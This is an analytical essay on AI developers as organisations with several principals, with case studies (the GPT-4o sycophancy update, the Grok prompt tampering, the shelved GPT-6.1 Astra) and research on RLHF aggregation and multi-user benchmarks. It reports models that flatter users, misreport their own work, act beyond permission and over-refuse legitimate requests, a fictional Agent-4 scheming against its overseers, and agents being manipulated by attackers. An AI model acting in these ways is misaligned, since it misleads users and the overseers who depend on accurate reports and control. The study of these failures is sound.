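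The two sides still disagree about why Altman was dismissed. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the company reported the firm's finding that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, said in a podcast interview that May that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Each side was defending its own conduct, so the episode is much better evidence of who could prevail at OpenAI than of whether its leaders were fighting over safety.

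### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and how the model used recent data. OpenAI tests many such changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

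Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. A user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 0.25 and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.675 to 0.60. Two teams then each make a change that raises the weight on approval by 0.05. With either change alone, the weight is 0.30 and the candid answer still scores higher, 0.65 to 0.62. With both, the weight is 0.35 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.625. Neither team would have found the problem by testing only its own change. Cyert and March's departments, each solving its own problem, can produce the same kind of result.

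Before the launch, groups at OpenAI had different powers over the update. Safety evaluations could block it, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, could only advise. Some of them had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. The process included no specific test for sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

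OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' doubts alone, and it chose to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

This may not have been a conflict of goals. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and everyone involved may have wanted a candid assistant. A single decision-maker who trusted user data more than a few testers' impressions could have made the same mistake. But anyone who inferred the company's goal from the deployed system would have been wrong, concluding on Friday that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic assistant and by Tuesday that it had changed its mind.

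OpenAI then changed its decision rule and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. If the company keeps to this, testers' doubts will count for more, but some harmless updates will be delayed. The commitment does not specify who may block a launch or who may overrule them.

The account comes from the company whose decision it explains. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison had called that post "relatively thin", and Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more thorough. The admission that OpenAI launched despite its testers' doubts is the most believable part, because it makes the company look worse. The suggestion that the cause was a gap in measurement, and not a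 wish to keep users coming back, is more convenient for OpenAI. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy, has also disputed the company's later account of the 2019 launch of GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

### Changes to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version that answers posts on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change broke company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had got around its code review for prompt changes.

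xAI's rule on paper was that a change to the prompt needed a second person's approval. In practice, one person could make the change alone. A company that works this way may deploy a system that reflects the wishes of its most extreme member with access, even if nearly everyone else disagrees.

The risk of an unauthorised change to a prompt grows with the number of people who can edit it. If 50 employees have access and each has a 0.1% chance of making an unauthorised change in any month, the chance of at least one such change in a year is about 45%. A reviewer who sees every edit and stops 95% of the unauthorised ones would reduce the chance of one getting through to about 3%. A unitary model can't be used to estimate either figure because it doesn't represent individual employees or their access.

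Earlier, in February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice changes, provided that the published text is the one xAI uses.

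The claim that the May case reflected a division within xAI depends on a company statement that nobody outside xAI could check. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* found the statement imprecise about who was responsible. xAI issued the statement after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, and by then someone had deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

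Musk had himself accused South African politicians of promoting the genocide of white people, as SpaceDaily noted, so Grok's output could have come from an employee defying the company, an employee hoping to please its owner, or an instruction from above. His accusation does not show that he ordered the change or knew of it. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but a chatbot cannot determine who put an instruction in its prompt.

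Review would not help against a bad instruction that the company itself had approved. In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic replies (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

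### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

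Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* retells Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal in more detail. The new model finished demanding tasks without help more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and wrote better, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle.

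In the imaginary developer, the product team would have wanted the persistence and the safety team the restraint. There is little evidence that OpenAI's teams divided this way. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* credits the safety team with finding the problems, but none of the reports describes a product team arguing for release. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so both teams might have opposed the launch.

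Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a committee of the board, as Goryachev explains. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* adds that the group consists of OpenAI staff and that Altman no longer sits on the board committee. Jain's remarks concern how well the model followed its instructions, not a danger threshold, so the decision may not have gone through this procedure. The reports give Jain's reasons but don't identify who made the decision.

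Two months earlier, OpenAI had placed the safety staff under Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, and made Jain their interim head. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety engineering a much earlier say in design and launch decisions, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The company denies disbanding it. A merged department might act more like a single decision-maker than two rival departments would, or it might settle the same conflicts where outsiders can't see them.

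Jain's word "bar" suggests one of Cyert and March's minimum requirements, while "trade-off" suggests weights. Minimums and weights can lead to different decisions. Suppose the model on sale scores 80 for usefulness and 70 for reliability, and a new one scores 95 and 60. With equal weights, the company would prefer the new model, by 77.5 to 75. With a minimum of 65 for reliability, it would reject the new model however useful it was. Under the same minimum, the company could accept a later model that scored 66 for reliability, though it would be less reliable than the one on sale.

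OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have been such a model. It launched on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So OpenAI did not require a new model to match the old one on every measure of honesty. It did accept some commercial disadvantage for safety, since stricter limits made the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

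The standard may have stayed the same between September and November, with GPT-6.1 falling below it and GPT-6.2 just above. Or it may have become less strict as the pressure to release something grew, since Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. Scores for both models on the same tests would help show which happened. OpenAI also had reasons to publicise its caution in September. Its agents had caused a series of security incidents, and the announcement came one day before its developer conference.

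### The chief executive as the single principal

One objection is that a chief executive or controlling owner settles disputes between teams, so a model that gives the company that person's goal will usually be right. The objection is strongest for large, deliberate decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026 over safety concerns, and that Altman explained the pause himself. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that staff could not continue their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Senior managers had set a condition, and the research teams had to wait. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this.

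The GPT-4o case partly supports the objection. The launch can be explained without assuming that people inside the developer had different goals, but they did have different beliefs, because some testers suspected a problem that the people who approved the update discounted. A chief executive who wanted a candid assistant would still have deployed a sycophantic one. The important choices, about reward signals and which tests to run, were also technical, and a chief executive might never hear about them.

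If xAI's statements were accurate, the Grok case counts against the objection, because Musk's control of the company did not stop an employee from rewriting the instructions of a system used by the public. His control may help explain how quickly xAI reversed the change. If the statements were inaccurate and the instruction came from above, Musk's goal would explain the episode better than xAI's account does.

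The chief executive, Altman, won in November 2023, which supports the objection. But he returned because nearly all the staff would have left without him, which suggests that, unlike a single principal, he could not always overrule them without loss to himself. A chief executive who owes his position to the staff may have to give weight to what they want, at least when many of them want the same thing and could easily find other jobs.

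Open letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier", signed by employees of AI companies in July 2026, give some evidence of what employees want. They show the signatories' views more reliably than the balance of opinion among their colleagues, who may have stayed silent because they disagreed or because they feared for their jobs. Signing a letter also doesn't give employees power over a release, and the 2023 letter worked because its signatories could carry out their threat.

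The companies also changed their positions that summer. Just before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios. By mid-September, the chief executives of both companies were calling for slower development. The employees' letter came first, but that does not show that it changed the executives' minds. The security incidents of July and August could have persuaded the staff and the executives separately, and calling for the whole industry to slow down also hurts a company less than slowing down alone.

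### A committee vote in "AI 2027"

A committee, rather than a chief executive, may make future decisions about the most powerful systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast in which a leading American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI system called Agent-4 that does most of the company's research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs, though not proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. They want to stop using it, but others answer that a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

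The story then splits into two endings, with the same company, rival and evidence up to the committee's vote. In one, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and the company returns to weaker systems that people can understand better before it moves forward again.

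When a committee is evenly divided, its average view reveals little about what it will do. If nine people vote by majority and eight of them are each independently equally likely to vote either way, the ninth decides the result 27% of the time. The outcome could therefore depend on who sits on the committee and who speaks to its least certain member.

*AI 2027* is fiction, so it is evidence of what its authors find plausible, not of how such a committee would behave. The story could have given the decision to one executive and still had both endings, depending on that person's doubts. A committee adds ways to change the outcome without changing anyone's mind, such as replacing a member or requiring a larger majority. If using Agent-4 had required seven votes out of nine, a committee split five to four in favour would have stopped using it.

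## AI systems trained and instructed by several principals

The standard methods of training and instructing an AI system combine many people's judgements into one score and many people's messages into one stream of text, so the system can end up serving a compromise that those people never negotiated.

### One score from many judges

Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judges compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), and trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual formula gives the probability that a judge picks y over z as

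1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Csaszar and Eklund use the same formula for a member approving a proposal, but replace the gap between the two scores with the member's utility.

Because each answer has only one score, the formula describes one judge who sometimes makes mistakes, or many judges who would agree if they made none. If 60% of the choices favour an answer, the reward model scores it slightly higher than the other answer. It would give the same scores if 60% of the judges were certain that the answer was better and 40% were certain that it was worse.

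Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens in the second case. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or the standard applied. If data is unlimited and every pair of answers is compared equally often, a reward model that can give any score to any answer ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

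Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often end up with higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. His work long predates its use in training chatbots.

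Suppose a customer asks the developer's office assistant to clear out a shared folder. Answer A deletes the old files at once, B lists them and asks before deleting, and C refuses. The product team's judges supply 60% of the comparisons and rank the answers A, B, C. The safety team's judges supply 40% and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score |
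|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (delete) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.31 |
| B (ask first) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| C (refuse) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.55 |

B gets the highest score, although most judges prefer A to B. The reward model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. It makes this error because it gives each answer a single score, which cannot match all three win rates at once, and B's perfect record against C raises B's score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same pattern, in which five people rank three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

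Borda count and majority rule can therefore give different answers, but B is not necessarily wrong. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda count favours answers with broad acceptance over answers that a narrow majority loves and others hate. In this example, asking first is nobody's last choice. Critics reply that Borda count can favour bland answers.

Whether B is a good compromise depends on how strongly the judges feel. If each group's utility runs from 0 for its worst answer to 1 for its best, and groups are weighted by their share of the comparisons, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4 plus 0.6 times its value to the product judges. B is therefore better than A if the product judges value it above ⅓. Their comparisons don't measure that value, so the reward model ranks B first whether they consider asking almost perfect or almost as bad as refusing.

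Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only such comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about a grant for low-income students, because most of the customers who rate it are well off and find the information slightly annoying, even though it matters a great deal to the others.

They also show that the ranking does match average utility when the hidden differences between judges act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. That is plausible for judges who share a standard and vary in care or mood, but not for two teams that agree about most answers and disagree sharply about deleting files.

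### Limits and extensions of the Borda result

Inconsistent judges can be more informative than consistent ones. A judge who thinks two answers are close will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, so her choices reveal something about how strongly she feels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to limit how bad the Borda winner can be. If β measures how reliably each judge picks the answer she values more, the best available answer has at most

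(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)))²

times the average utility of the Borda winner. With β = 1 this is about 1.2, and with β = 5 it is about 6.4. The bound grows without limit as judges become perfectly consistent. Two teams that apply opposite written guidelines to the letter are thus a harder case than a crowd of uncertain customers.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes another way to fit the comparisons, which provably converges to the population's average utility under certain assumptions. Those assumptions must exclude some of the cases covered by Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility proof, so a developer would need reason to think that its own judges satisfy them. Replacing the reward model with direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, does not automatically help either. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference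 Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that this method also often assumes that all judges have the same preferences.

Borda count does not reliably find compromises either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which one option has the highest overall utility but is not the best on any single question. Borda count instead selects an option that wins more comparisons.

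The ranking also depends on which answers the judges see. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, an answer's Borda count is its win rate against an answer drawn at random from those the developer samples for comparison. If A and B appear equally often in the assistant's samples, B ranks first only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the samples. With fewer refusals, A ranks first, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. An engineer who adjusts the sampling could settle the dispute between the two teams without knowing that it exists.

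Language models make this more likely because they often express one idea in many slightly different ways. Ten politely worded refusals add ten opponents that B always beats and A beats only 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often remove exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

A routine choice about data can matter just as much. Many developers ask several judges about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so discarding the minority's votes as noise reverses the outcome, and the assistant now learns to delete the files at once.

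Later training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the standard method, the trained chatbot's odds of choosing B over A equal its original odds multiplied by e^(βd), where d is the gap between their scores and β now measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. In the example, d is 0.31. If the original model chose A and B equally often, training with β = 1 would make B about 1.4 times as likely as A, and β = 10 would make it about 21 times as likely. The finished chatbot's choices may then show almost no sign that the judges were split 60 to 40.

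### Two standards in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, to test the effect of mixed standards. For half of its comparisons, judges picked the more helpful and honest answer; for the other half, they picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves receives no information about which standard applied to which pair, just as it would receive none about which team had supplied a label.

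They then showed their reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Training comparisons | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
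| Both, with a cautious reading of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the proposed remedy. The reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer, and the developer judges the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that does well on one standard and badly on the other has a wide range, so it is judged by a low score. This is close to rejecting any answer that does badly on either standard, and it almost halved the preference for harmful answers with a small loss of helpfulness.

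The range can also reveal a division that nobody recorded. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A developer could check its own labels the same way to see whether its judges applied different standards. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so it does not show how much the chatbots would have differed.

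A chatbot trained on a single reward model has a single training target, which fits the unitary model. But the weight each team gets in that target depends on how many labels it supplied and which answers were sampled. Unlike the weights in Critch and Russell's theorem, which shift with evidence, these weights stay fixed until the next round of training. In a related case, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o became sycophantic because several changes together altered the balance between reward signals.

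### Why judges exaggerate

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. The judges in the folder example reported honestly, but product judges who understood the method could falsely rank asking first below refusing.

| Product judges report | Safety judges report | Top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | B (ask first) |
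| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | A (delete) |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | C (refuse) |
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A | A (delete) |

If only the product judges lie, they get their favourite outcome. The safety judges can respond by pretending to like refusal best, but then the assistant learns to refuse, which every judge considers worse than asking first. No row of the table is stable, because in each row one of the groups can gain by changing its report.

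*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for systems that learn from human behaviour. In an ordinary assistance game, the human and the AI system share a reward function, so the human has good reason to teach the system well. With several principals, each person has a private reward function, and the system tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person wants the system to favour their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

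They apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a procedure has more than two possible outcomes and no participant can dictate the result, then at least one participant has no way of expressing her preferences that is always best. She will sometimes do better by adapting her behaviour to what the others do. Using lotteries does not help much. Gibbard showed in 1978 that they avoid the problem only if they are mixtures of procedures that allow just two outcomes and procedures that let one person choose.

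A team can gain by exaggerating its preference when it helps train a shared assistant. Suppose a developer's assistant learns how many steps to take before checking with a person, on a scale from 0 to 10, by averaging what two teams demonstrate when they operate it. The product team wants 6 steps and the safety team wants 2. If both demonstrate what they want, the assistant learns 4. If the product team demonstrates 10 instead, the average rises to 6. If the safety team responds by demonstrating 0, the assistant learns 5, and neither team can get closer to its preferred number by changing its demonstration. The developer can't tell from these demonstrations how many steps either team wants.

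A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that a similar calculation works against a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations. A computer can quickly find the most useful misleading demonstration. In a small simulated grid world, the best demonstration for one person depended on what the other person wanted and was not always the route she would have taken for herself.

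Teams have more reason to be honest when the demonstration is real work. Suppose each team bears the results of its own demonstration and cares about them as much as about what the assistant does later. If a team's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite number, the product team's best choice falls from 10 steps to 7 and the safety team's rises from 0 to 1. The assistant learns 4, as it would from honest teams. Both teams still exaggerate by one step, because a small exaggeration barely worsens the result of a team's own demonstration.

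When people choose among discrete options, the reward they would lose by lying can be enough to stop them from exaggerating at all. Let β be the weight that people put on the reward from their own demonstration relative to the reward from the system's later behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. For a single choice, someone who lies loses at least one unit of reward, weighted by β, and gains at most M from the system's behaviour. If the difference in reward between someone's best and second-best choices can be as small as γ, β must be greater than M/γ.

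Even a smaller stake reduces how often people have a reason to vote dishonestly. When three people vote on three options and ties are broken at random, the share of possible preferences that give someone such a reason falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

These conditions are hard to meet when training a popular AI system. A paid judge who compares two answers is not affected by either of them, so her β is close to zero. An engineer who uses the assistant for her own work has a stake, but the finished product may act millions of times for every hour she spends demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration falls as the system acts more often. Requiring people to earn part of the reward themselves is therefore a better safeguard for a tool that one office trains for its own use than for a general chatbot.

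The best-known example of manipulation in the follow-up is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. This shows that users will feed a system extreme inputs when they face no consequences, but it doesn't show that a developer's own teams will do the same. Teams that work together for years may have other reasons to be honest.

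### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

After training, a system takes instructions from several sources at once. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, both rank the AI company first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the person who uses the product. OpenAI calls the business a "developer", but Anthropic's term, "operator", avoids confusion with the AI company. Both companies revise these documents, and this comparison uses the Model Spec of late 2025 and the constitution of January 2026.

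| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Root rules, system messages, operators, users, then default guidelines | Anthropic, operators, users |
| Strictness | Higher levels override lower ones | A rough order of trust, with some protections for users that operators cannot remove |
| Who speaks for the company | The Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Anthropic's official decision-making processes |
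| Conflict within a level | A later message normally replaces an earlier one, and a conflict between root rules means doing nothing | An operator can specify which user has authority over what |

OpenAI uses the channel an instruction arrives through to determine whether it counts as the company's own. Root rules come only from the published Model Spec and related policies, so even a system message cannot change them. Anthropic instead relies on its official processes, which have the final say when principals disagree about safety. An employee who bypasses those processes, for instance by training Claude without authorisation, does not speak for the company, and Claude should stop helping. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, and it may refuse the company itself if it asks for something seriously unethical.

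In the terms used for agencies, Anthropic's constitution treats the company as a collective principal, whose will is whatever its decision rule produces. This is more precise than telling a model to obey "Anthropic". Under this standard, the employee whom xAI blamed for rewriting Grok's instructions would have had no authority to do so. But Claude cannot observe how Anthropic makes a decision. It sees text and, during training, whatever examples someone chose. An instruction that came through the proper process may look the same as one that did not, and unauthorised training could weaken Claude's disposition to object to such training.

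### Conflicts within one level

Ranking principals by level resolves a conflict only when the instructions come from different levels. If an operator forbids the assistant to delete files and a user tells it to delete them, the assistant follows the operator. But if two managers at the same company are both users, and one tells the assistant to delete the files while the other tells it to keep them, the ranking doesn't determine which instruction it should follow.

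OpenAI's preference for the later of two conflicting messages works well when one person changes her mind, but when two people disagree it favours whoever spoke last and gives each a reason to send another message. Its rule for conflicting root principles works like a committee in which every member has a veto, so the outcome depends on what happens when the system does nothing. Doing nothing is usually safe when the request is to write something, but less obviously safe when an assistant is halfway through moving a customer's data.

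Anthropic's approach lets the operator divide authority among users by subject. One user might control a project's design and another its budget. This works well until a decision involves both subjects, as when a design change needs more computing time. If the operator hasn't specified which user has authority over such a decision, the assistant has to determine that itself.

The same gap exists within the developer. Suppose Anthropic's official process approves both one team's training data that rewards finishing tasks without interruption and another team's data that rewards asking first. The trained model's behavior will reflect some balance between the two aims, but that balance may depend on the number of examples of each, as in the reward model, rather than on any decision about how much weight each aim should get.

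### Tests with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing models serve several people at once. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models in simulated workplaces. In the first task, up to ten users with numbered levels of authority send requests, some of which conflict, and the model must choose which to follow and carry them out. In the second, the model guards confidential information that only some users may see, while others try to trick it. In the third, it arranges a meeting between people who may not reveal all their constraints at first.

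All scores in this selection run from 0 to 100. The first score combines two kinds of error, accepting instructions the model should refuse and refusing instructions it should accept.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
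| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models are good at following a stated order of authority. They are worse at coordinating people of equal standing, and even GLM-5.3 failed to arrange a valid meeting a fifth of the time. Some models kept secrets partly by refusing people who were authorised to have the information. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it served authorised users only about 60% of the time.

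Yang and colleagues report that nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. Their control experiments suggest that conflict explains only part of this drop. For four models, they also presented each user's requests separately, which removed any conflict. Each pair of figures gives accuracy first on the scenarios with compatible requests, then on those with conflicting requests.

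| Model | All users together | One user at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9, 73.6 | 87.3, 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4, 77.3 | 86.4, 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3, 49.7 | 61.0, 55.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.0, 60.2 | 66.9, 71.2 |

If conflict between users caused the whole decline, the decline should disappear when each user is alone. It does for Qwen3 30B and mostly does for GPT-4o mini. For the two stronger models, most or all of it remains, which suggests that the tasks in the conflicting scenarios were harder even without the conflict.

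The meeting task gives stronger evidence that serving separate people is difficult in itself. Yang and colleagues replaced the participants with a single organiser who knew everyone's calendar and answered for all of them. The constraints stayed the same, but each of the four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the constraints were available from the start. A company could apply this result by appointing one person to instruct its assistant, but that person would first have to get her colleagues to agree, whereas the organiser in the experiment only read from calendars.

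A developer that tests its assistant with one user and sells it to teams could overestimate some risks and underestimate others. GPT-5.2 leaked something in 32% of cases when its only user was trying to extract a secret, but nothing when legitimate users were also present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected secrets better when the attacker was alone. All four models in this comparison served authorised users better when dealing with them one at a time.

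Job titles also affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score fell by 6.7 points when the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. The other three models' scores hardly changed. A model that assumes that senior people have more authority could favour a product director over the junior safety engineer who has the formal power to stop a launch.

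Yang and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The workplaces and users were synthetic, and success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users. The chat interfaces had no separate channels for different users, so all their messages arrived in one block with names attached. The benchmark tests whether a model obeys explicit rules, not how it should combine preferences when there are no rules. Under the published prompt for the first task, the model must put the user with higher authority first, but it has no rule for a conflict between equals. Such conflicts, the hardest case for a divided developer or agency, are therefore largely untested.

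### Loyalty against an outside party

PrincipalBench, another benchmark from 2026, tests a different problem despite its name. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study an AI agent that represents one principal in a conversation with an outsider whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who asks $15,000 and would accept $12,000. The buyer presses it to reveal the minimum, then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave. A loyal agent keeps the minimum secret and refuses the offer, but still summarizes the owner's own notes when she asks.

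Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the benchmark's 75 items, each under three sets of instructions, and used other language models to judge whether the agent had harmed its principal. Nine models did so in less than 20% of cases, GLM-4.6 in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5 27B in 75%. The last three rarely leaked anything and mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, which would have counted as successes in a test that measured only leaks.

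Li and Shi prompted the agent to treat the outsider as an unverifiable stranger. This helped some models but made the overcautious ones refuse even more. It also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger. In 12 test cases designed to provoke this mistake, the agent refused its principal in 9. Adding a short label to each message to identify the speaker reduced this to 3.

Li and Shi found that changes to prompts and training that reduced leaks also increased refusals, and vice versa. They argue that this trade-off is structural, but their evidence comes from a limited set of methods, and most of the training experiments used small models. The outsiders were language models following scripts, so a skilled human negotiator might do better against the agents. Li and Shi also did not test the same models on ordinary requests from one person, so it is unclear whether the cautious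 ones refuse too much in general. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents for negotiating bills and similar disputes, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

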